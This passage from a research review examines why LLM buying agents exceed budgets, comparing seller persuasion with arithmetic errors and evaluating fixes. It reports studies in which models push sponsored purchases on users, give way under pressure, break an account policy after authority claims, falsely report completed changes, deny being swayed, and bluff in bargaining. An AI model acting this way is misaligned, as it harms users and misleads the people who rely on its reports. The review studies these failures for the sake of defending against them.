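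Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. The sponsor's influence came through the operator's instructions, so this is neither persuasion by a seller nor prompt injection. The agent serves two parties with conflicting interests, and the user may not know about the other party.

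Two further tests come closer to simulating a budget by limiting the user's money, though they measured recommendations rather than purchases. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the sponsored one in 21.4% of cases on average. When the user could afford neither, the average was 31.5%, although the models should have recommended neither flight. In this second test, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the sponsored flight to poorer users in 93.3% of cases.

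*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. The rate was 81% for Qwen3.5-9B and 73% for Qwen3.6-35B, both released in 2026, so the problem has not disappeared with newer models. The replication did not include the leading closed models of 2026.

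Their first attempt also shows how easily such measurements can go wrong. A language model judged each answer, but the limit on its reply length was so low that it often returned nothing. The software recorded those cases as unclear, which lowered the sponsored rate to 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%. The team found the fault only because the two numbers disagreed.

Users could avoid most of the effect with one sentence asking for a neutral comparison table first. The rate then fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the two from OpenAI.

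## How an experiment can separate the two causes

The comparison of five kinds of seller was inconclusive because changing a seller's personality could also change its prices, not just its words. In a cleaner experiment, researchers change one thing at a time and check whether the violation disappears.

If a violation disappears when the seller's words are made neutral but its prices and facts stay the same, persuasion caused it. If it disappears when the agent is given a correct running total, a competence error caused it. For example, the office agent paid $108 because a seller talked it into a $15 warranty. An experimenter can repeat the purchase with the same warranty at the same price, but without the seller's remarks about how awkward a failed lamp would be. If the agent now declines the warranty, the seller's words caused the violation. For the agent that dropped a ten when adding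 up its basket, the experimenter can tell it that the bulbs bring the total to $105. If the agent then leaves them out, the addition error was the cause.

One rerun proves little, because a language model can reply differently to the same conversation. An investigator would have to rerun the conversation many times from the moment before the purchase, both with and without the seller's plea. Suppose the agent accepts an over-budget offer in 30 of 100 reruns with the plea and in 6 of 100 without it. Then about 24 of the 30 acceptances depended on the plea, assuming that the plea never makes the agent refuse an offer it would otherwise accept.

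Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays of this kind on 11 models. Each replay contains a question, the model's answer, one line of pushback from a user and a request to answer again. The control omits the pushback and is otherwise identical. On one moral question, Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict in all 21 earlier attempts. It kept that verdict in the control and reversed it when the user disagreed. The questions were about morals and arithmetic, but the method would work equally well on a saved negotiation, where researchers could delete the seller's plea and keep its price.

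### Keeping the prices and facts the same

In a live negotiation, the seller's prices have to come from something other than the model that writes its messages, such as the formula in *TERMS-Bench*. Zhang and colleagues also ran that test without messages, with Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-4o-mini each bargaining over prices alone 240 times. Against five of the six kinds of opponent, the models kept at least as much of the available gain as they had when the opponent wrote messages. This is close to the experiment needed here, but every negotiation had an affordable price, and the comparison measures gains, not whether the models broke their limits.

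A formula keeps the seller's pricing rule the same, but its prices may still differ. If friendly words lead the agent to raise its offer early, the formula uses that higher offer to set later prices, and the rest of the negotiation changes. The comparison then measures the total effect of the words, including their effect through later prices. A fixed list of prices would isolate the words better, but the seller's prices would no longer depend on the buyer's offers.

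The facts are harder to hold constant, because sales talk often includes factual claims. "Only two packs left" is a good reason to decide quickly if it is true. Tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, have the same problem. According to *BASIL* (2025), a prompt meant to apply pressure may also introduce valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be acting rationally. Both versions of the seller should therefore say that only two packs are left, but only the version that applies pressure should beg the agent not to let its colleagues down.

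The neutral version also needs to resemble the pressing one in other ways. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) tested how two small models respond to evidence and to pressure from people such as managers and customers. Their neutral message kept the same person and layout and removed only the push towards a conclusion. Some of the differences they found between models changed when they used a different control. Huang and Zhang found that padding as long as an explanation, but with no argument in it, gave a model's earlier answer much of the protection that a real explanation gave. The neutral seller's message should therefore be about as long as the persuasive one.

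To test only for arithmetic errors, the experiment should show some agents just the running total, such as $105. A message that the basket "comes to $105, which is over your $100 limit" would also remind the agent of the limit and tell it that the basket exceeds it. The other agents should get a message of the same form with an irrelevant number, such as an order reference. The total should include delivery and any earlier purchases that count toward the limit.

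Even a correct total won't prevent every competence error. Zhang and colleagues gave agents the exact probabilities of their opponent's hidden limit, urgency and bargaining stance. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible play, and it left GPT-4o-mini slightly worse off. A total is much easier to use than a set of probabilities, but the buyer of the men's cologne still thought $60 was within its $56 budget when both figures were in the same sentence. The number of violations that a running total prevents is therefore a minimum for the number caused by incompetence.

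### Four versions of one shopping task

With two kinds of seller and two kinds of agent, every shopping task runs in four versions. The violation rates below are invented.

| | No running total | Correct running total |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral seller | 8% | 1% |
| Pressing seller | 26% | 15% |

Each cause has two effects, depending on whether the other is present:

- Pressing words add 18 points without a total (26 − 8) and 14 points with one (15 − 1).
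- A missing total adds 7 points with a neutral seller (8 − 1) and 11 points with a pressing one (26 − 15).

Now apply the causal test to the worst version, where 26 of every 100 purchases break the budget. Neutral words would remove 18 of these violations and a correct total would remove 11, which makes 29. Yet making both changes removes only 25. The extra 4 come from counting some violations twice, because either change would remove them. This is the interaction between the two causes:

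26 − 8 − 15 + 1 = 4

Suppose the agent makes a $10 addition error and believes that the bulbs would bring its bill to $95. It wasn't planning to buy bulbs, but it gives in to the seller's pressure because they seem to fit the budget. The shop charges $105. The agent would never have added the bulbs if the seller had been neutral, and it would have refused them if its total had been correct. The violation required both the pressure and the addition error, so it makes no sense to attribute it to only one of them.

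The 25 points therefore split into 14 for pressure alone, 7 for the missing total alone and 4 for the interaction between them. Guo and Cui instead average each effect over the two levels of the other factor, which here would give 16 points to pressure and 9 to the missing total, also adding up to 25. Averaging is convenient, but it assigns half of the interaction to each cause by convention. Publishing all four rates lets readers calculate the split themselves.

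The 4 points are also a net figure, equal to the violations that needed both causes minus those that either cause alone would have produced. A violation of the second kind still occurs when the experiment removes only one cause, so under the simple causal test neither cause is responsible for it. If 3 violations in 100 were of this kind, 7 would have needed both causes, and the table would look the same.

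An average effect can hide opposite changes. If a seller's pressure leads the agent to buy in ten tasks and to leave in ten others, the violation rate may not change. Guo and Cui therefore also record how often pressure changes an answer in either direction.

A real interaction could be negative. Huang and Zhang pushed back on models' answers to arithmetic questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in 15% of its replies without pushback, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six politely worded pushback lines. Most of the recalculations ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way without showing any work, and when a user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. A pushy seller might likewise cause one shopping agent to recheck its basket and another to abandon a correct total.

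*TERMS-Bench* provides tentative evidence that knowing a reference price protects agents against an opponent's language. Models suffered a loss when that language reflected the opponent's true stance. Zhang and colleagues retested 11 models on real Amazon products, where the agent knew a reference price, and the loss shrank in all of them. The real products also had a different range of prices, so the reference price may not explain the whole reduction.

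Finding an interaction takes far more data than finding the effect of pressure. With 500 purchases in each version, the 18-point effect would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, but the 4-point interaction would have one of 2.8:

√[(0.08 × 0.92 + 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.26 × 0.74 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 500] ≈ 0.028

Bringing that down to 2 points would take about 1,000 purchases in each version. Each purchase should be a different task, because running 50 tasks 20 times each provides much less information about shopping in general. Guo and Cui therefore treat each of their 36 scenarios as one observation, however often they repeat it.

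### Deals that can and cannot succeed

Pressure may matter most when a deal is infeasible, meaning that no affordable price exists. The experiment should therefore also vary feasibility, which doubles the number of versions from four to eight. Suppose high-pressure wording raises the violation rate by 30 percentage points in infeasible deals and by 6 in feasible ones. The average effect would be 18 points if half the deals in the study were infeasible, but only 8.4 if one in ten were.

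Feasible and infeasible deals should look alike to the agent. Zhang and colleagues build both around a midpoint price. With a midpoint of $100 and a gap of $10, a feasible deal has a buyer who can pay up to $105 and a seller who will take as little as $95. Swapping the two limits makes the deal infeasible. A smaller gap makes it harder for the agent to tell which kind of deal it is in.

When the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost and the seller never sells below cost, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, any completed purchase must exceed the budget. The experiment should also count over-budget offers. In *TERMS-Bench*, about 37 of Qwen3.6-Plus's 1,800 negotiations contained a critical violation, a category that includes offers beyond the model's own limit.

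Scoring feasible deals separately shows which agents stay within budget by buying little. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 both never agreed to an infeasible deal, so a count of infeasible agreements alone would rank them equally. But GPT-4o-mini closed only 52% of the feasible deals, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99%.

The remaining problem is that some negotiations end before the agent receives an over-budget offer. Counting only the negotiations that reach one can make a seller seem persuasive when it isn't. Suppose that with a neutral seller, 50 of 100 negotiations reach an over-budget offer and the agent accepts 5, or 10%. A rude seller names the same prices, but in 30 of those 50 negotiations the agent leaves before the offer arrives. It would have refused all 30 offers, so it still accepts 5, now out of 20. Its acceptance rate rises to 25%, even though the rudeness didn't persuade it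 to accept any more offers.

*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) illustrates a similar problem. Among completed deals, buyers got much better prices in Korean than in English. But the language also affected which negotiations ended in a deal, so the study reports the gap only as a description of those deals, not as evidence that using Korean gets buyers better prices.

Researchers can avoid this problem by starting every run at the same over-budget offer. Every agent in every version then has a chance to overspend, and one that leaves has refused the offer. If researchers also run full negotiations, they should report budget violations as a share of all those negotiations, including any that ended early.

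### Willingness to accept and ability to tell offers apart

An agent can accept too many over-budget offers because it is too willing to buy or because it can't tell which offers it can afford. Signal detection theory separates these causes using two rates. H is the share of affordable offers the agent accepts, and F is the share of over-budget offers it accepts.

The theory pictures the agent as forming a noisy impression of how affordable each offer is and accepting when the impression passes a threshold. Two numbers describe the agent:

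d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Sensitivity, d', is how far apart affordable and over-budget offers seem to the agent, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position. A negative c means the agent tends to accept offers, and a positive c means it tends to reject them.

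| Agent | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Eager | 0.97 | 0.25 | 2.56 | −0.60 |
| Confused | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0 |

The eager and confused agents both accept a quarter of the over-budget offers, so counting violations can't distinguish them. The eager agent can tell affordable offers from over-budget ones as well as the careful agent can, but it is more willing to accept any offer. The confused agent is no more willing than the careful one, but it is worse at telling the two kinds of offer apart and turns down a quarter of those it could afford.

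A lower c often indicates persuasion, since pleading gives the agent a reason to accept any offer, and a lower d' often indicates incompetence, since a missing total makes offers harder to tell apart. But persuasion can lower d' too. A seller might argue that "your manager would surely approve another eight dollars", which is relevant only when the offer is over budget. If that raises the careful agent's F to 0.25 and leaves H at 0.90, d' falls from 2.56 to 1.96, although the agent's arithmetic is as good as before. A seller could also lower d' by hurrying the agent into skipping its calculator or by hiding the price in bundles.

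A competence error can also look like willingness to buy. An agent that always forgets the $9 delivery charge will underestimate every bill by $9. It will then accept more offers of both kinds, which lowers c but may hardly change d'. The signal detection measures can't identify the cause by themselves, so they work best inside the four-version experiment, where they describe how each change altered the agent's decisions.

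A buyer may sensibly refuse an affordable price in the hope of a better one, and H would then partly measure how hard it bargains. Take-it-or-leave-it offers for things the principal needs would avoid this. The experiment can also measure H and F with identical baskets by changing only the budget, since a $105 bill is affordable with a $110 budget but not with a $100 one.

A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite. The usual correction adds half an acceptance and one offer, so 0 out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101. With this correction, d' for an agent that never accepts an over-budget offer depends heavily on how many offers it received. The best recent models would probably need large baskets and bills close to the limit to make enough mistakes to measure.

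The formulas also assume that the agent's impressions are equally noisy for both kinds of offer. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the corresponding assumption on three small models answering trivia questions, and it failed in all 42 conditions. Suppose impressions of over-budget offers vary 0.6 times as much as those of affordable ones, a ratio within the range found in that study. If the careful agent merely becomes more willing to buy, so that F rises from 0.10 to 0.25, H rises to 0.95 and d' appears to fall from 2.56 to 2.32. The formula would therefore cause part of the apparent confusion. Asking agents how confident they are in each decision would give several pairs of H and F, which could be used to check the assumption.

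Cacioli also found that raising temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed both sensitivity and the criterion. All versions of the experiment should therefore use the same temperature.

### Giving way on answers and breaking a policy

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection to models under pressure from users. They picked questions that each of seven models answered consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then pushed for a different answer. H is the share of conversations in which the model gave way to a user who was right, and F is the share in which it gave way to a user who was wrong.

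| Model and type of pressure | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, plain disagreement | 46.0% | 4.0% | 1.64 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Luna, repeated demand | 82.6% | 24.7% | 1.61 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, plain disagreement | 79.1% | 55.3% | 0.68 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, cited textbook | 92.7% | 97.3% | −0.45 | −1.66 |

GPT-6 Luna gave way to a wrong user six times as often when the user kept repeating the demand as when the user simply disagreed. Its sensitivity (d') barely changed, so it had become more willing to change any answer, right or wrong. Some of the increase may be due to the model having more chances to give way, because the repeated demand could run for five turns and the plain disagreement for three.

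When the user cited a textbook that DeepSeek-V3.2 couldn't look up, the model gave way almost every time and lost what little ability it had shown to tell a correction from a mistake. Citations lowered d', the measure of that ability, in four of the seven models, which is good evidence that persuasion can damage judgment as well as lower resistance. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have done better with citations than without them.

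In a second test, the same models managed customer accounts. They were allowed to change a customer's email address only if the system reported that the customer had passed verification, and simulated customers pressed them to do it anyway. Five models never broke this policy in 960 unverified conversations each. One of the five, Llama 3.3 70B, had given up correct answers in at least 96% of conversations under every type of pressure, so giving way on answers did not predict policy violations. Ministral 3B broke the policy in 58 of the 672 unverified conversations that passed the study's checks, and 45 of the 58 violations followed a claim of authority.

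A spending limit is more like the email policy than like a trivia answer, so a model's score on an ordinary sycophancy test probably doesn't predict well whether a seller can push it over budget. The system told the tested agents whether the customer had passed verification, which is like giving a shopping agent the correct total. An agent that has to work out its own total might hold firm less often. The use of a single template for all 30 scenarios also limits the result.

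The account test also shows why an experiment should log payments instead of relying on agents' reports. Ministral 8B falsely told a fifth of the verified customers that it had changed their address.

### Clues when nobody can rerun the purchase

An investigator often has only the records of past purchases. Several patterns in them can point towards one cause or the other, but they are weaker evidence than changing one thing and trying again.

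Errors on both sides of the limit suggest carelessness, because a careless agent should sometimes think an affordable basket is too expensive, while a seller pushes only towards higher spending. But when an agent compares shops, even balanced errors can lead mostly to overspending. Suppose the limit is $100 and four shops sell the same goods, one for a full bill of $99 and the other three for $103. The agent misjudges every bill by $5, too high or too low with equal probability, and buys whatever looks cheapest if it seems to be within the limit.

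Half the time, the $99 bill looks like $94, and the agent correctly buys there. The other half, it looks like $104. The agent then buys from one of the more expensive shops if at least one $103 bill looks like $98, which happens seven times in eight:

½ × (1 − ½³) = 7/16 ≈ 44%

The agent breaks its budget in 44% of purchases without any seller influencing it, even though its errors in reading prices average zero. If there were only one shop, charging $103, the figure would be 25%, so searching more widely makes the problem worse. This happens because choosing the lowest apparent price favors prices that the agent has underestimated. The purchase records would contain only overspending, which looks like the result of persuasion by a seller. Only a log of every price the agent read, including those it rejected, would show that the errors balance out.

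The size of an overrun can also help separate the two causes. If the bill is exactly $10 above the agent's own total, the agent may have failed to carry a ten when adding. If the difference equals the delivery charge, it may have forgotten that charge. But persuasion can also produce exact differences like these, for example when a seller talks the agent into adding a fixed-price warranty. Small overruns are also ambiguous, because a seller that has learned the buyer's limit may ask for only a few dollars more.

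Addition errors should also become more common as baskets grow. If an agent has a 2% chance of getting each item wrong, it will make at least one mistake in about 10% of five-item baskets and 33% of 20-item ones. But a larger basket also gives a seller more to talk about and may make the agent easier to persuade. Huang and Zhang found that mild pressure on moral questions had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's own answers were split than when they all agreed. An agent that is unsure of its total may be similarly easy for a seller to reassure. A violation rate that rises with basket size therefore doesn't rule out persuasion.

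An investigator with access to the agent can ask it for the total, but should do so in a copy of the conversation because the question might prompt the agent to check its sums. A wrong answer shows that the agent didn't have the right figure, but the seller may still have talked it into the purchase. A right answer doesn't establish that the agent knew the total when it paid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually wrote out its arithmetic only after a user had challenged it, so a shopping agent might work out the correct total only when asked.

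The agent's stated reasons are the easiest clue to collect. When models gave in to a user's message, Basta and colleagues asked them whether the message had changed their answer. Most models usually said it had, but Ministral 8B denied it in 30.5% of the cases in which it had dropped a correct answer, and Ministral 14B in 16.4%. These figures are rough because the three people who checked how the explanations were classified often disagreed.

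Pressure can cause what looks like an arithmetic error in the transcript. In one of Huang and Zhang's replays, Claude Haiku 4.5 had worked through 54 steps of a calculation and reached an answer on the correct side. When a user disagreed, the model said it had recalculated, but it showed no working and gave a new, wrong number. In the control, which deleted only the user's line, it kept the correct answer.

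## Fixes inside the agent: calculation, reasoning and training

A fix can help even when the purchase record can't show whether the agent miscalculated or gave in to the seller's persuasion. Each fix below should remove some causes of overspending but not others.

| Fix | What it should prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Wrong sums | Wrong inputs, persuasion |
| Running total kept by software | Forgotten orders | Misread prices, persuasion |
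| Re-reading the bill at checkout | Wrong prices and quantities, missed fees, invalid coupons | A decision to pay anyway |
| Hiding the budget from the seller | Overpayment within the budget | Most budget violations |
| More reasoning | Wrong comparisons, possibly giving in | Weak bargaining |
| Training with a budget penalty | Over-budget offers, whatever the cause | Errors the training didn't cover |
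| Offers set by ordinary code | Wrong comparisons and giving in on price | A wrong budget, a misread price, predictable offers |

### Calculators, running totals and the final bill

A calculator fixes only arithmetic errors, and bargaining over a single product involves little arithmetic. No test in the JD.com tasks varied the calculator alone.

Software can keep a running total of the agent's spending and show it to the model before each decision. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a module that does this for tool calls. At each step, it adds the number of calls used and remaining for each tool to the agent's input. A shopping version would show dollars spent and dollars left, but a test with tool calls can't show how much overspending it would prevent.

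Agents' own estimates are a poor substitute. *BAGEN* (2026) found that agents' budget forecasts were systematically too optimistic and changed between the first turn and later ones. Forecasting spending is harder than remembering it, but a bad forecast can also cause overspending. An agent that buys light bulbs early because it expects delivery to be cheap may not have enough left for delivery.

An agent that sees the right numbers may still break a limit. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu and colleagues gave a seller agent, at each turn, its cost and a list of every offer so far. Before training, the agent still went below its cost in about a quarter of negotiations.

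Re-reading the bill at checkout should catch more kinds of mistake than using a calculator would, because the bill reflects every price, quantity, coupon and fee. An accurate checkout page would have exposed GPT-4.1's misapplied voucher, for example. Re-reading would also catch a price the seller had misstated earlier. None of the experiments described so far measures how much overspending this check prevents.

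Hiding the budget from the seller mainly addresses overpayment, but the 2025 consumer-market experiments, where many buyers disclosed their budgets, didn't test this fix. It could even give buyers more chances to exceed their budgets, because a seller that doesn't know the limit may ask for more than the buyer can pay.

### Reasoning on and off

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B as a buyer with its reasoning mode on and off. The table shows how often it offered more than its budget.

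| Seller | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 25.39% | 6.25% | 75% |
| Begging | 16.80% | 6.25% | 63% |
| Insulting | 53.32% | 12.70% | 76% |
| Unyielding | 70.51% | 21.48% | 70% |

The rate was 45 percentage points higher with the unyielding seller than with the neutral one when reasoning was off, and 15 points higher when it was on. The smaller gap could mean that reasoning made the buyer more resistant to pressure, but reasoning also reduced the rate with the neutral seller by a similar proportion.

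Fewer mistakes per offer could explain both changes. Suppose again that the buyer makes two offers to the neutral seller and six to the unyielding one, with the same chance of a mistake each time. The neutral rates then predict these rates with the unyielding seller:

Reasoning off: 1 − (1 − 0.2539)³ ≈ 58%

Reasoning on: 1 − (1 − 0.0625)³ ≈ 18%

The recorded rates were 71% and 21%, so fewer mistakes could account for most of the smaller gap, even if the buyer became no firmer. A firmer buyer could also produce the same pattern, because the neutral seller also refuses offers and pushes for a high price. The success of reasoning therefore doesn't show what causes the overspending.

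Reasoning can help an agent catch its own numerical errors. In one of the published negotiations, a Qwen seller with a cost of $23.24 wrote in its private thoughts that $25 was below its cost, then immediately corrected itself. A buyer could use its private thoughts to remind itself of its limit or to decide that an insult is no reason to pay more. The buyers wrote a short private thought before each move even with reasoning off, so this test compares a little reasoning with a lot.

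Results for other models varied. With the unyielding seller, reasoning cut the rate of over-budget offers from 24.02% to 3.91% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 6.25% to 1.95% for DeepSeek-V3.1, but GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 2.34%. GPT-5.4 made no over-budget offers to this seller in either mode. These comparisons are better evidence about reasoning than the earlier one between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, because those two models differed in their training.

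Reasoning did much less to reduce overpayment. With reasoning on, Qwen3-30B-A3B saved 9% of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost in its deals with the neutral seller, compared with 5% with reasoning off. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) scored newer models on how much they saved and whether they got the product they wanted. In single-product negotiations, reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by about 8% and slightly lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's.

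### How the trained buyer learned its limit

The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained started as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a different release from the model in the reasoning test. In each of 60 rounds of training, it bargained over 64 products, eight times each, with a neutral seller that used the same starting model. Software scored every negotiation that ended in a deal:

reward = (budget − price) ÷ |budget − seller's cost|

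The men's cologne from the earlier example has a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24, so the gap is $32.76.

| What the buyer does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Buys at $30 | 0.79 |
| Buys at $56 | 0 |
| Walks away or runs out of messages | 0 |
| Offers $60 | −1 |

The buyer gets a −1 penalty for an over-budget offer, even if the seller would have accepted it. Walking away scores zero, so the buyer never gains by exceeding its budget to get a deal. Buying at exactly the budget also scores zero, which gives the buyer a reason to bargain for a lower price.

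The absolute value in the formula matters when the seller's cost is above the budget. If the cologne cost the seller $70, a sale at $70 would score (56 − 70) ÷ 14 = −1. Without the absolute value, the score would be +1, and training would reward the buyer for overspending. Software stops the seller from selling below cost, so the best the buyer can do in such a case is walk away and score zero.

The training method compares the eight attempts at each product. It makes the buyer's responses in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If seven attempts at the cologne end without a deal and one ends with a $60 offer, the average reward is −0.125, so the update strongly discourages the $60 offer and slightly encourages the other responses.

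The paper describes the −1 penalty as applying to prices the buyer proposes. If the software doesn't count accepting a seller's price as a proposal, agreeing to pay $60 would score only −4 ÷ 32.76, or about −0.12. Walking away would still be better, but the incentive to do so would be much weaker.

The table compares the buyer before and after training, on the products set aside for testing.

| Seller | Over-budget offers, before training | Over-budget offers, after | Deals, before | Deals, after |
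|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.35% | 0.10% | 73.4% | 92.0% |
| Begging | 7.81% | 0.20% | 59.4% | 76.6% |
| Insulting | 18.95% | 0.20% | 35.4% | 73.2% |
| Unyielding | 36.72% | 1.17% | 0.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.40% | 0% | 60.5% | 75.0% |

With the unyielding seller, the number of negotiations with over-budget offers fell from 188 of 512 to six. The buyer closed more deals with every seller, so the drop didn't come from buying less. It also overpaid far less. In its deals with the neutral seller, it saved 84% of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, up from 24%.

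### Arithmetic, firmness or lower offers

The reward doesn't depend on why the buyer went over budget. A buyer gets the same −1 whether it misjudges $60 as less than $56 or compares them correctly but gives in to the seller. Training could therefore have improved the buyer's number handling, its resistance to pressure or both.

Training could also have kept the buyer away from its limit. In the first 12 rounds, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. The untrained buyer opened at $50 for the cologne, while the trained one opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and bought at $30. A buyer that starts that low may never get close to its $56 limit in six messages, so the negotiation may not test its arithmetic or its firmness.

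*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* provides evidence that a penalty can teach a limit without this change in prices. Liu and colleagues trained a seller with a penalty of −1 for going below its cost. In the first 12 training steps, the share of negotiations in which it went below cost fell from about 25% to 0.5%. Its completed deals stayed close to cost throughout those steps, at around 5% of the way from cost to list price, and it learned to charge more only later.

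The buyer also nearly stopped making over-budget offers within the first few rounds. Learning this fast probably means that training taught the models to apply a comparison they could usually already make, and to treat the limit as binding, rather than teaching them arithmetic from scratch. This is an inference from the timing, because neither study tested number comparison separately before and after training.

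A direct test would give the buyer, before and after training, the same take-it-or-leave-it offers just above and just below its budget, with messages that are either neutral or pressure it to buy. If training improved only number handling, the trained buyer should still accept more over-budget offers when pressured. If training improved only resistance to pressure, the trained buyer should still make mistakes when the messages are neutral.

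### How far the training should carry

The buyer trained only with a neutral seller, yet it stayed within budget in nearly all its negotiations with the other three roles and in all of those with GPT-5.4. This is encouraging, but none of these sellers had practised against the buyer, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, practice made opponents much more profitable.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* used the trained buyer as the opponent for a seller learning to make a profit, which could have provided a harder test. But software intercepted any over-budget offer and had the buyer try again, so the experiment can't show how often the buyers would have exceeded their budgets.

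The budgets may also have been too uniform. The cologne's budget is 80% of its list price, the rule Xia and colleagues used throughout their benchmark. If every training budget followed that rule, the buyer could have learned to stay below a fixed share of the list price without using the budget itself much. Testing it with budgets at 50% and 110% of the list price would show whether it had.

Each training negotiation also involved just one product and one price. The buyer had no practice with delivery charges, coupons or earlier orders, so there is little reason to expect it to make fewer mistakes when buying a basket of several products.

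Automated negotiators without language models have also had trouble in unfamiliar markets. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested a bargaining program, trained only on isolated negotiations, in a simulated freight market. The program played a carrier selling transport, and it won business in 62% of negotiations when the market was balanced and 16% when customers were scarce. A second program trained against rivals avoided this drop, but it earned poor returns because its input values in the test differed from those in training. The study measured business won and profit rather than broken budgets, but it suggests that good results with a few kinds of seller are weak evidence of how an agent will perform in a new market.

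The training also rewarded bluffing. The buyer told the cologne seller that it could "go no higher" than $30, although it had $56. A principal who wants an honest agent would need to include honesty in the reward.

### Letting ordinary code set the offers

Xia and colleagues took the price decision away from the model in 2024. In their design, called OG-Narrator, a short formula sets the buyer's offer and a language model only writes the message that goes with it:

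offer = (0.5 + 0.5 × turn ÷ maximum turns) × budget

For the cologne, the offers start at $28, reach $42 halfway through and end at $56. The code accepts the seller's price if it is no higher than the current scheduled offer. The model can misjudge $60 or be swayed by an insult, but neither affects the price. The design therefore prevents over-budget offers caused by competence errors or persuasion, provided the code has the right budget and reads the seller's price correctly.

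The formula worked well with the weak models of the time. Some had trouble even playing the buyer, and Qwen-7B mistakenly acted as the seller from the start in 99% of conversations. Across the seven models tested with and without the formula, it raised deal rates in feasible negotiations from 14–62% to 76–90%. Phi-2, a small model not trained for chat, had 47 valid negotiations out of 930 without the formula and 890 with it.

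The seller, GPT-3.5, partly explains this success. Buyers using the formula also closed 66% to 88% of the infeasible deals. They couldn't exceed their budgets, so the seller must have sold below its cost. A price floor in the seller's software would have prevented those sales.

The formula doesn't prevent overpayment, because a seller that knows the schedule can double the first offer to work out the budget, then wait for the offers to rise. The model that writes the messages doesn't need to know the budget. Withholding it would stop the model from disclosing the figure in words, but a seller could still infer it from the offers.

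Oh and colleagues tested the design again in 2026 with newer models and a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. In single-product negotiations, six buyers using the formula closed 36% of deals on average, compared with 96% when the models chose their own prices. The researchers blame the formula's rigid schedule, which doesn't adapt to the seller. Patient sellers kept negotiating without reaching a deal, and impatient ones left before the offers had risen far enough. But the main results don't count budget violations, so some of the extra deals closed by models choosing their own prices may have been over budget.

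A buyer's messages seem able to influence a seller even when a fixed rule sets the buyer's prices. All six buyers used the same price formula with the same seller, yet GPT-OSS-120B closed 4.9% of its deals and Gemini-3-Flash closed 76.7%. Unless GPT-OSS-120B often broke the required format, its messages were probably much less effective.

### Later versions of the split

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, made the schedule more flexible. Their agent works for a freight broker that buys transport from carriers. It has a minimum rate, a target rate and a maximum it must never exceed. A formula raises its offers from the minimum towards the target:

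offer = minimum + (round ÷ last round)^(1/β) × (target − minimum)

β is 3 divided by the percentage gap between the minimum and the target. With a minimum of $1,800 and a target of $1,836, the gap is 2%, β is 1.5, and the agent has given up 63% of the gap by the halfway point. With a target of $1,980, the gap is 10%, β is 0.3, and the agent has given up only 10% of the gap by then. The agent therefore concedes faster when there is less to save.

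The broker's target can also change during a negotiation, for example when fuel prices jump. If the new target is below the last offer, the agent repeats that offer. Otherwise, it continues from its last offer towards the new target. Carriers' messages cannot change the formula, which also protects the price from prompt injection.

Across 115,125 simulated negotiations, the agent never withdrew an offer to make a lower one. It reached agreements about as often, and saved about as much, as a GPT-OSS-20B broker that chose its own prices. GPT-OSS-20B is a small model, and a stronger one might have bargained better than the formula.

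The freight tournament by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues also supports using separate pricing programs. They tested nine language models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters against the two strongest programs. The models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. However, the models were relatively small and ran on one workstation, and one of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, mostly failed because it took too long to reply. The result is therefore weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

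Sellers can use the same split to protect a minimum price. *FishBargain* (2025), an agent for people selling second-hand goods online, chooses a counteroffer at random from a range based on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest acceptable price. A language model then writes the reply.

The price in the message still has to match the price the code sets. If the code offers $56 but the model writes "fine, $60", a seller could hold the buyer to $60. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues instruct the model that writes the messages to copy the price exactly and add no new information. For real purchases, software should also check each message before sending it, because the model can fail to follow that instruction.

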